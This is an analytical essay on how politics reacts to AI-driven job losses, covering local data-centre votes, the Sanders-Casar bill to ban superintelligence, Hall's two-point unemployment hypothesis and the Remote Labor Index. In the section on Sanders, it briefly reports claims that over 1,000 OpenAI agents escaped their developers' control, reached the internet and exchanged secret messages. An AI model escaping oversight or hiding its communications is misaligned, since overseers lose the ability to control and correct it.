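Chinese labour law already gives some workers a defence against being dismissed because of AI. An employer may end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration case about a worker who had collected map data by hand and was dismissed after the company automated the task. The panel decided that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not a major change in circumstances.

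This reasoning could apply to private employers in any industry, which makes it broader than California's bans. It mainly makes replacing existing staff more expensive. It does not prevent automation, because an employer can still negotiate a departure, move the worker to another job or pay for an unlawful dismissal. An employer can also avoid the cost by automating the work of people who leave instead of hiring replacements.

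### Which of these measures could slow AI

The disclosure laws do not themselves slow AI, nor would the benefits in Wyden's bill. California's rules for schools, the university and clinics could slow the use of AI there, but they cover a small part of one state's economy. SB 947 makes one use of AI slightly more expensive. AI companies can sell the same models to other customers, so none of the laws in force is likely to reduce how much the companies spend on developing new models.

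Among the proposals, the data-centre tax would affect AI development most directly. The token tax would mainly affect use, though high enough rates could also reduce the revenue that pays for new models. Both would limit development far less than Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI.

Even the narrow laws met heavy opposition. A campaigner for them told Merchant that the Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry had put millions of dollars into fighting them. Several bills passed only after legislators weakened them. Garekar says Washington has been even more hesitant because AI job losses are spread out, technology companies are major donors, and unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce at risk. A rise in unemployment could change how spread out the losses are without changing the industry's donations or the unions' reach.

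## The data-centre votes of November 2026 and the bill to pause advanced AI

Limits on data centres could slow AI development more directly than most laws written in response to AI job losses. On November 3, 2026, voters in dozens of American communities voted to restrict data centres, mainly because of electricity bills and other local costs. A bill to pause advanced AI was pending in Congress at the time, and its sponsors mostly cited the danger of losing control of the technology. Job losses seem to have played a small part in both the votes and the bill.

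### What voters decided

The November 2026 ballots included 41 local measures affecting data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven. Supporters of restrictions won 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

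| Type of restriction | Where voters chose it |
|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio |
| Ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio |
| Ban written into the city charter | Edgewater, Florida |
| Public vote before a project costing over $450 million can go ahead on a former industrial site | Janesville, Wisconsin |
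| Refusal to open an area of land to data centres | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Moratorium, other restrictions or advice to officials | Several communities in Illinois |

A limit of 25 megawatts is roughly the average electricity use of 20,000 American homes. Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, a city of 20,000 people, could use up to 56 times as much. Residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

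Residents started most of these votes. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) listed 38 measures for the year as of September, 31 of which had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Nine of the 38 were advisory, so officials could ignore the result.

Some reports give the result as 46 of 47 instead of 40 of 41. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives the larger total, which covers the whole year up to November 13. It includes six measures that voters decided on other dates, and restrictions won all six. Four more votes were due in December, including one that residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, had forced on whether the city could issue up to $55 billion in bonds for two data-centre projects.

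### Electricity bills mattered more than jobs

Most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports a Gallup figure of 70%, with nearly half of Americans strongly opposed. These figures don't explain why people object. The campaigns and press reports suggest a rough order of motives, but they are weaker evidence than a poll that asked people for their main reason.

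**Electricity bills** probably mattered most. In Georgia, anger about them had already helped Democrats win two seats in 2025 on the commission that regulates utilities. Democrats won a third in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Betz (2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and Mahoney (2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*) also emphasise energy costs.

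**Water, pollution, land and noise** came next. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, campaigned to halt data-centre construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, with no condition about jobs.

**Anger at technology companies** helped too, especially where they received public money. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, which one research group projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers." But hostility to the industry's wealth was not enough by itself. On the same day, a proposed tax on Californian billionaires appeared to be losing, though a well-funded campaign and leading Democrats opposed it.

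**Jobs** come last in this order. In local debates they were mainly an argument for building, since developers promise construction work and tax revenue. That argument is weak in the long run, because a large data centre typically employs only about 100 full-time workers once finished, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. A local ban helps residents who worry about noise or water use, but it does almost nothing to protect the town's workers from AI. If Piqua keeps Meta out, a Piqua accountant can still lose work to a model running in another state.

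Fear of job losses may still have added votes. Cameron writes that it partly drives the opposition to AI, and a data centre is the only part of the industry that many people have been able to vote on. In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking about jobs.

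But most of the results probably did not depend on these voters. Several Ohio restrictions won about 70% or more of the vote. A measure that won 70% to 30% would have passed even if half its supporters had stayed at home.

### How long the limits could delay construction

A developer that one town rejects can look for land in another, so states matter more than towns. Texas matters most, with 41% of the computing capacity that companies plan to add in the United States in 2028, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026).

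Companies had already started building most of the data centres they expected to open in 2027, so a short halt would mainly affect the following year. If builders finished the 2028 capacity at an even pace through the year and every Texan project slipped by six months, half of the Texan capacity, or about 20% of the national total for 2028, would arrive in 2029. The delay would be smaller if developers moved projects to other states, and larger if the Texas legislature didn't finish by the end of its session in mid-2027.

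Curi reports that nearly two thirds of the capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres. Neither estimate includes how long delays would last. Most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

Attempts to slow data-centre construction before the election were either temporary or "struggled to advance," according to Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, links that veto to the spread of local ballot measures. Aliaga still expects the opposition to bring longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays.

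November's results make a repeat of that outcome less likely. The governors-elect of Maine and Georgia, Hannah Pingree and Keisha Lance Bottoms, both want a pause. In September, even Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas whom Hinojosa went on to defeat, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data-centre permits. If a pause ends once a state has written rules on water and electricity, companies can still build, but at a higher price. These limits therefore seem more likely to delay some projects by months than to cap AI.

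### The bill to ban superintelligence

The strongest development limit before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban *superintelligence*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that could match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

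The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

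The number of jobs the bill would protect depends on how broadly regulators read its definitions. Casar says it would not pause all AI. If the ban covered only future systems, employers could keep replacing workers with today's models. But the first definition could cover some models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on September 3 that the company's new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The bill bans deployment as well as development, so a broad reading could stop employers from using such models.

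*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but did not endorse the bill, calling instead for "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would take effect without one.

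One part of the bill, government safety tests before an AI system's release, has wide support in principle. In an October poll of likely voters by a Republican pollster, 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio favoured such tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). But voters who support testing do not necessarily support a pause, and a narrower bill could require only the tests.

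### Prospects under a Democratic Congress

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by December. On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. This had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare one, and no vote followed (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

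Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee responsible for health, education and labour, and could call AI executives to testify about job losses. But if the new bill goes to the Commerce Committee, as the earlier one did, another senator will decide whether it advances.

Democrats are also divided on a pause. Support comes mainly from the party's progressive wing, which gained an ally when Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan. Other leading Democrats have proposed taxes, as well as benefits and retraining for workers who lose their jobs. Legislators who want AI to keep improving can support these measures more easily than a pause.

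President Trump is the largest obstacle to a mandatory pause. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so unless Trump changes his mind, a pause is unlikely to become law before the next president takes office in January 2029. Hearings could still help prepare for a later pause by letting members of Congress take positions early, as votes on trade did long before anyone raised tariffs.

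### How Sanders moved from jobs to human survival

Sanders's campaign began with concern about job losses. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (October 2025), by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, more than 60% of all payroll jobs. It projected that machines would replace almost half of truck drivers, nearly two thirds of accountants and about nine in ten fast-food and counter workers.

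These figures are not a reliable forecast. Sanders's staff asked ChatGPT to predict how AI would affect particular industries, according to an article from The Hill quoted in Slashdot's *Senate Dem Report Finds Almost 100 Million Jobs Could Be Lost*. A chatbot's answers measure, at best, how exposed jobs are to AI, not how many jobs employers would cut.

| Date | What Sanders did | Main argument |
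|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Released the report on 100 million jobs | Job losses and inequality |
| March 2026 | Introduced a bill to halt data-centre construction | Jobs, safety and local costs |
| Summer 2026 | Proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a public stake in AI companies | Sharing the wealth |
| September 2026 | Introduced the bill to ban superintelligence | Loss of control |
| December 2026 | Declared AI a national emergency in a speech | Human survival, with jobs among other harms |

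The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the U.S. Senate bill from March, would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. One condition was "policies in place to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence". Others covered safety reviews, consumers' electricity bills, the environment and local consent. The bill opens with ten warnings, mostly from technology executives, and six of the ten are about machines replacing workers.

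Six months later, the emphasis had shifted away from jobs. Neither the official summary of the superintelligence bill nor its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), mentions them. The announcement instead describes AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, including more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and exchanged secret messages. In the December speech, Sanders still warned of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", but the larger theme was human extinction (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*).

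Several things could explain the change. The summer's incidents gave Sanders vivid evidence of lost control, while unemployment was falling. The heads of AI companies were also warning about the technology in public, so Sanders could quote them to support his case. The argument from survival also fits a pause better, because people who think superintelligence might kill everyone have a reason to stop companies from building it at all, while people worried about work could ask for severance pay, retraining or a ban on replacing nurses.

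Sanders may also have become more worried. Either way, he seems to consider survival the stronger argument for stopping AI development, and he is an experienced campaigner. His shift is weaker evidence about voters. In a Politico poll, about two thirds of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, but the limits that voters had passed came from campaigns about electricity, water and land.

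Different arguments seem to work for different limits on AI. Unions won rules for particular workplaces by arguing that AI threatened jobs, residents stopped data centres by pointing to local harms, and the campaign for a pause warns of human extinction. Rising job losses could add support to all three, but would probably strengthen demands for workplace rules first, because those rules protect workers most directly.

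### Unions disagree about data centres

Organised labour is not united behind limits on AI development. Days before the midterms, the AFL-CIO said it was writing its own AI bill. Its president, Liz Shuler, said, "Data centers will be built." The federation wants safeguards for workers but does not oppose building them.

The AFL-CIO's membership helps to explain this. It includes unions of electricians and other building workers as well as unions of teachers, writers and office staff. Data centres give the building trades work now, and Goldman estimates 319,000 extra construction jobs. The models that run in those buildings may later displace members of the other unions. A halt to construction would certainly take work from building workers now, in order to reduce job losses that the other members might face later.

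Sanders tried to satisfy both with his March bill. Data centres built after the moratorium would have had to create union jobs, pay the usual local wages and train apprentices. But under the bill, construction could not "commence or proceed" until Congress had passed the required laws. Electricians at unfinished sites would have had to stop work, with no date for returning.

This conflict is sharper than the one over Chinese imports, because few American union members had jobs that depended on those imports growing. If AI displaces many office workers, their unions may come to support a pause, which would give the building trades a reason to oppose those unions. A federation that represents both groups can more easily ask for limits on how employers use AI than for a pause, because such limits don't take work away from electricians.

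## How much unemployment would be enough: the two-point hypothesis

The limits on AI that passed in 2026 came while unemployment was low, and the broadest of them had little to do with jobs. A large rise in unemployment might produce a stronger reaction. Andrew Hall is a political scientist who co-wrote the study of how legislators responded to Chinese imports. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026), Hall predicts that a real populist backlash will start if the unemployment rate rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame.

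Hall uses "backlash" to mean concrete demands for punitive policies, as opposed to anxiety or dislike. Hall expects these to include bans on using AI in particular industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, much heavier taxes and action against the largest AI companies. Hall saw little of this in May. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI. Hall also wrote that no bill had yet responded to mass displacement with populist measures. This claim overlooked Senator Sanders's March bill to halt data-centre construction, partly over job losses, though the bill had little chance of passing.

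### The voting estimate behind the number

Hall calls the two-point figure "obviously arbitrary", but draws it from research on presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment, a smaller effect than before American politics became so polarised. If unemployment rose two points before the 2028 election, the Republicans would therefore lose about two points of the vote, which Hall says would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. After a rise of five or six points, as in the Great Recession of 2007–09, Hall would expect a Republican wipeout.

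But the same arithmetic gives a lower threshold. When one point of the vote moves from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by two. In 2024, Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two points each, and could not have won the election without at least one of them. A one-point rise in unemployment would have been enough to change that result, while in a more lopsided election even three points might not be. The estimate is linear, with each additional point of unemployment shifting as many votes as the last, so two points is not a special threshold.

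It also concerns who wins elections, and a new president could respond to unemployment with benefits, public works or tariffs rather than limits on AI. The research gives good reason to think that rising unemployment would hurt the party in power. The claim that this would lead to limits on AI is Hall's own judgement.

### Why people who keep their jobs would react

A two-point rise in the unemployment rate would add about 3.4 million unemployed people, and Americans cast roughly 155 million votes in 2024. If half of the newly unemployed had supported the president's party and all of that half switched to the other side, the party would lose 1.7 million votes, or 1.1 points of the vote. Many would not switch or would not vote, so most of a two-point loss would have to come from people who still had jobs.

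Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that economic downturns change far more votes than the people directly harmed could account for. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg explain this with a theory they call "mecro-economic voting", in which voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing, including friends and neighbours, and pay less attention to official statistics. Someone with a secure job may vote differently after a friend loses one.

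This could increase the political effect of a hiring freeze, because a graduate who can't find work usually has parents who vote. But where these people live also matters. If AI mainly displaces office workers in large Democratic cities, many of their friends will live in states that Republicans lose anyway. Hall thinks this pattern is possible but hard to predict. Office jobs often combine many different tasks, so employers may find simpler jobs easier to automate completely, even if AI is better at some office tasks.

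### How many jobs AI would have to eliminate each month

In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, a rate of 4.0%. With a labour force of 170.5 million, a rise of two percentage points would add 3.4 million unemployed people, about 24 times the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November.

That comparison is only a first approximation, because it sets the number of people unemployed at one moment against job cuts spread over 11 months. Many people who lost a job in January had found another by November. The two are related by:

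U = F × D

Here U is the number of extra unemployed people, F is the number who become unemployed because of AI each month, and D is the average number of months they stay unemployed. The formula holds once as many of these people leave unemployment each month as enter it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) gives 7.07 million unemployed people in October, of whom 3.39 million had become unemployed since the month before. The ratio of these numbers implies an average spell of unemployment of 2.1 months. If people displaced by AI left unemployment that quickly, AI would have to put about 1.6 million more people out of work every month to keep an additional 3.4 million unemployed (3.4 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.6). For comparison, employers laid off or dismissed about 1.8 million people for all reasons in June, according to the *Job Openings and Labor Turnover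 Survey July 2026* (2026).

People displaced by AI would probably take longer to find work. The bureau's *A-35. Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026) shows that people who were unemployed in November had been out of work for an average of 28.1 weeks, or 6.5 months. This is much longer than the average spell of 2.1 months because long spells are more likely to be under way on the date of a survey. Suppose ten people lose their jobs each month, and nine find work after one month and one after a year. The average spell is (9 × 1 + 1 × 12) ÷ 10 = 2.1 months, but at any time 21 people are unemployed, and 12 of them are in year-long spells.

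So 6.5 months could be a reasonable guess for how long people stay unemployed when their occupation is shrinking, but it is not typical of unemployed people in general. The table shows how much the answer depends on that guess. Employers attributed an average of about 12,900 job cuts a month to AI in 2026.

| Average time unemployed | New job losses needed each month | Multiple of monthly AI-attributed cuts |
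|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 1.6 million | 126 |
| 6.5 months | 530,000 | 41 |
| 12 months | 280,000 | 22 |
| 24 months | 140,000 | 11 |

Employers' announcements miss many losses, so the true multiples are probably lower. But Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's net effect, about 11,000 fewer jobs a month, leads to a similar conclusion. Even if each lost job left someone unemployed for a year, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. FRED's *Labor Force Flows Employed to Unemployed (LNS17400000)* (2026) shows that the number of people moving from work into unemployment fell by 338,000 between June and July, more than twice the AI-attributed cuts of the whole year.

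The average spell of unemployment would also lengthen as more people lost work. In December 2012, when the labour market was still recovering from the Great Recession, 39% of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, according to *Table A-12. Unemployed persons by duration of unemployment*, compared with 29% in November 2026. If AI displaced many people from similar occupations at once, they would compete for the same openings and stay unemployed longer. Fewer job losses per month would then be enough to raise the unemployment rate by two points.

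*AIPolitics 15*, Saunders's reply to Hall, cites the economist Alex Imas, who argues that as AI makes many things cheaper, people will spend more on services they want from a human, such as care and mentoring. If those services hired displaced workers quickly, unemployment might never rise by two points, however many jobs AI eliminated.

### Displaced people whom the unemployment rate leaves out

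Many people who lose a job for good do not stay unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, for reasons such as a plant closure or an abolished position. By January 2026, 66.1% of them had work again. Another 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force, according to the bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). That leaves fewer than one in five still unemployed. A two-point rise in the unemployment rate would require slightly more additional unemployed people at one time than the survey counted as displaced over all three years.

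AI could therefore push many people into retirement or worse jobs without coming near Hall's threshold. The apparent loss of a million people from the labour force since November 2025 is not evidence of such displacement. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, cites an experimental series that corrects for January's new population estimates and shows the labour force growing by 337,000.

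### Forecasts from economists and from Anthropic's chief executive

Most economists do not expect a two-point rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. Hall reports that the economists' overall forecast was unemployment of around 5%. Their median forecast was 6% in a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI could run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

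Hall quotes a much higher figure from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

| Forecast | Unemployment rate | Extra unemployed people | Monthly losses needed if each lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' overall forecast for 2030 | About 5% | 1.7 million | 140,000 |
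| Economists, if AI progresses rapidly | 6% | 3.4 million | 280,000 |
| Amodei, low end | 10% | 10.2 million | 850,000 |
| Amodei, high end | 20% | 27.2 million | 2.3 million |

These figures use the labour force of November 2026. The economists' unemployment forecast under rapid progress is exactly two points above that month's rate, but this is partly a coincidence. Unemployment was about half a point higher when many of them answered, so they were predicting a smaller rise than the table implies. They also gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. Saunders notes that forecasters have tended to underestimate sudden technological change, so 14% may be too low.

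Economists expected many more people to leave the labour force than to become unemployed. In the rapid scenario, they predicted that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall to 59.1% by 2030. The share was 61.8% in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). The difference is about 7.5 million people, more than twice as many as a two-point rise in unemployment would add to the unemployed, although an ageing population would account for some of it. The economists were very unsure, and their forecasts ranged from 54.7% to 62.3%, leaving out the highest and lowest tenths, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

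*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the working paper behind the survey, reports that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Faster progress in AI is therefore only a weak reason to expect unemployment to reach Hall's threshold.

### Past recessions and the limits of 2026

A two-point rise in unemployment is not enough on its own to bring about national limits on technology. Unemployment has risen by at least two points around every American recession since the 1970s, and none of those recessions led to such limits. In April 2020 a record 22.5 million people were unemployed, according to CEIC's *United States Current Population Survey*, over three times as many as in November 2026.

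These recessions do not refute Hall, because few people blamed technology for them. In 2020 the cause was obviously the pandemic. The Great Recession gives Hall some support, because many people blamed the banks and Congress restricted them in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. But the banks had also needed public money to survive, so Congress had reasons besides unemployment to restrict them. If AI companies were profitable and had not asked for a rescue, the case for restricting them would depend more on the lost jobs.

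The tariffs on China show that a much smaller loss can eventually be enough. Chinese imports eliminated at most about 24,000 American jobs a month between 2000 and 2007. If each displaced worker had been unemployed for a year, the national rate would have been about 0.2 points higher, a tenth of Hall's threshold. When the first tariffs took effect in February 2018, unemployment was 4.1%. Job losses concentrated in one sector, in places that could decide elections, mattered more than the national rate.

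Some kinds of limit also don't require a rise in unemployment. The local restrictions on data centres, California's new laws and the drivers' victories over robotaxis all came while unemployment was falling.

Hall could reply that these measures are not the backlash the essay predicts. The essay cites the writer Matthew Yglesias, who sees the campaigns against data centres mainly as ordinary opposition to nearby construction, and the motives behind November's votes largely fit that view. The union victories protected particular groups of workers. No national limit has passed because of job losses, so the hypothesis could still hold for laws of that kind. But nobody has been able to test it, because neither of its conditions has been met.

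Even a two-point rise that people blamed on AI might lead to benefits or retraining instead of limits on AI. Hall's figure is most useful as a rough estimate of how large a shock could decide a presidential election.

Widespread blame of AI may be less likely than a two-point rise in unemployment, since an ordinary recession could also cause that rise. Hall wants AI companies and the government to collect better data before unemployment rises. Saunders agrees but doubts that the companies will be reliable sources. Citing reporting by Jasmine Sun in the New York Times, Saunders says that Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models, while OpenAI has stopped internal studies, including one on long-run economic forecasts. But voters may blame AI without waiting for data, because their employer did or because a candidate tells them to.

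### If the economy grows while jobs disappear

Hall expects AI to cause a kind of unemployment whose political effects are hard to predict from past elections. In a normal recession, output falls as people lose their jobs. If AI replaces workers, the economy could grow quickly while millions are unemployed, which Hall calls "jobless prosperity". In the economists' rapid scenario, annual growth is 3.5% and the richest tenth of Americans hold 75% of the country's wealth by 2030.

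The estimate of one point of votes per point of unemployment might fail if AI raises both unemployment and growth. Suppose the president's party loses half a point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and another half point for each point by which growth falls. If each extra point of unemployment in past recessions came with a one-point fall in growth, a researcher would find that the party lost a full point of the vote per point of unemployment. Now suppose AI raises unemployment by two points and growth by one. The party would lose one point because of unemployment and gain half a point because of growth, for a net loss of 0.5 points instead of the 2 points the estimate predicts.

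Hall thinks voters would be angrier in this case, because they would see others getting rich from the technology that had replaced them. That is plausible, and the lack of a recession would make AI easier to blame. But most people would still have jobs, and many would own shares or homes that were rising in value. A growing economy would also give the government more tax revenue to compensate displaced workers, if it chose to.

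AI companies and their investors would also be better able to resist limits. Hall argues that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had weakened the financial elite along with everyone else. An AI boom would make these companies and investors richer just as voters began to demand limits on them. Hall considers the Industrial Revolution the closest precedent, and political institutions took most of a century to adjust to it.

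The survey gives some idea of what the public would ask for. In it, 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee, and 47.9% of the public supported a universal basic income. A job guarantee would directly replace the jobs displaced workers had lost, without restraining AI. Of the six policies in the survey, only a tax on computing power would have restrained AI. The survey did not ask about a ban, so the results do not show how many people would prefer one.

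Growth therefore makes it clearer what to blame for job losses, but it may also make voters punish politicians less. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so the two-point figure is least reliable in the scenario Hall proposed it for.

### A proposal to use unrest to ban frontier AI research

Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone see mass unemployment as an opportunity to limit AI development. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025, *Philosophy of AI*) argues that a backlash against rapid automation could lead to an enforceable international ban on research into the most advanced systems.

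Sterri and Skjelbred start from an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that survival may require such a ban, and that AI accidents could persuade people to support it. They find relying on accidents unpromising because companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, a very large one might come too late, and there may be no warning at all. They think job losses are more likely and harder to explain away.

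In this account, AI first replaces workers faster than they can retrain, and some stop trying to retrain because they expect AI to take their next job too. Unions and perhaps small businesses then organise across borders and press governments to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens employment. The freeze also prevents systems that could threaten humanity, even if most of its supporters care only about work.

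The plan depends on job losses coming quickly. If they come gradually, new jobs appear, governments offer small concessions and workers blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, for a time, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income.

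Earlier disputes contradict that claim. Dockworkers and screenwriters won limits before machines had displaced many of them, while English farm labourers suffered badly and got no law. AI has so far displaced Americans mostly through reduced hiring, the kind of gradual loss that Sterri and Skjelbred say prevents workers from organising.

Sterri and Skjelbred's next step, from anger to a ban on research, is weaker still. People in Western Europe who lost jobs to robots often turned to parties that blamed immigrants. Workers who do blame AI can demand rules against replacing them, which would protect their jobs more directly than a ban on new models. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a ban on deployment alone would have weak support and would leave research free to continue. They are right that research would continue, but the limits unions have won are on deployment. The largest American union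 federation wants protections for workers and accepts data centres.

An international ban would also need China's agreement. Workers in China cannot form independent unions, so American unions that won a ban at home would have no comparable partner there to press for one. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and increase tension between countries, which would make any agreement harder to reach.

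Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan is also ethically doubtful. They defend it on the grounds that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. That justifies automation for its benefits, but it does not obviously justify opposing help for displaced workers in order to make them angrier. Workers would also have little reason to trust campaigners who had encouraged their displacement. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that one group could speed up automation while another built the coalition, but they admit that the plan might defeat itself if the public learned of it.

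Finally, AI could become dangerous before enough people lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that widespread automation should come earlier, because advanced models are so expensive to develop that companies must first sell products to convince investors. But investors also pay for profits they expect years later, and a company can earn a great deal from AI that helps people with their work without replacing them.

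## Whether the reaction would come in time: political lags and the pace of AI

Sterri and Skjelbred's plan would fail if AI became dangerous before enough people lost their jobs, and so would any other limit that waits for job losses. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best AI agent's completion rate on one test of freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The tariffs on Chinese goods came 16 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. A national limit on AI could come much sooner, but even a fast political reaction would probably take more than two years.

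### What the Remote Labor Index tests

The test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), is built from 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

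An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does.

In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. More than a third of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and some files would not open. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2, the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3%. The best rate doubled about four times in just over a year and can double only once more.

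Some of the improvement came from the way testers ran the models. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. An employer could do the same, so these gains are real. But the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and spending that much would save a client little on the half of projects that cost $200 or less.

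Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones, so a freelancer with a week-long commission is not necessarily safer than one who does small jobs.

### Why success on the index is not yet displacement

An agent that completes 41.3% of projects fails on nearly six in ten, and the client has to work out which ones. The index's evaluators needed about 11 minutes to check each project, and they had a professional's finished version to compare it with, which a real client would not have. AI checking did not work well in July, when an automated judge passed 17.9% of one model's projects and human judges passed 6.25%.

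The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and those activities take up much of the day in most office jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though the six included the two most capable models by Epoch's measure.

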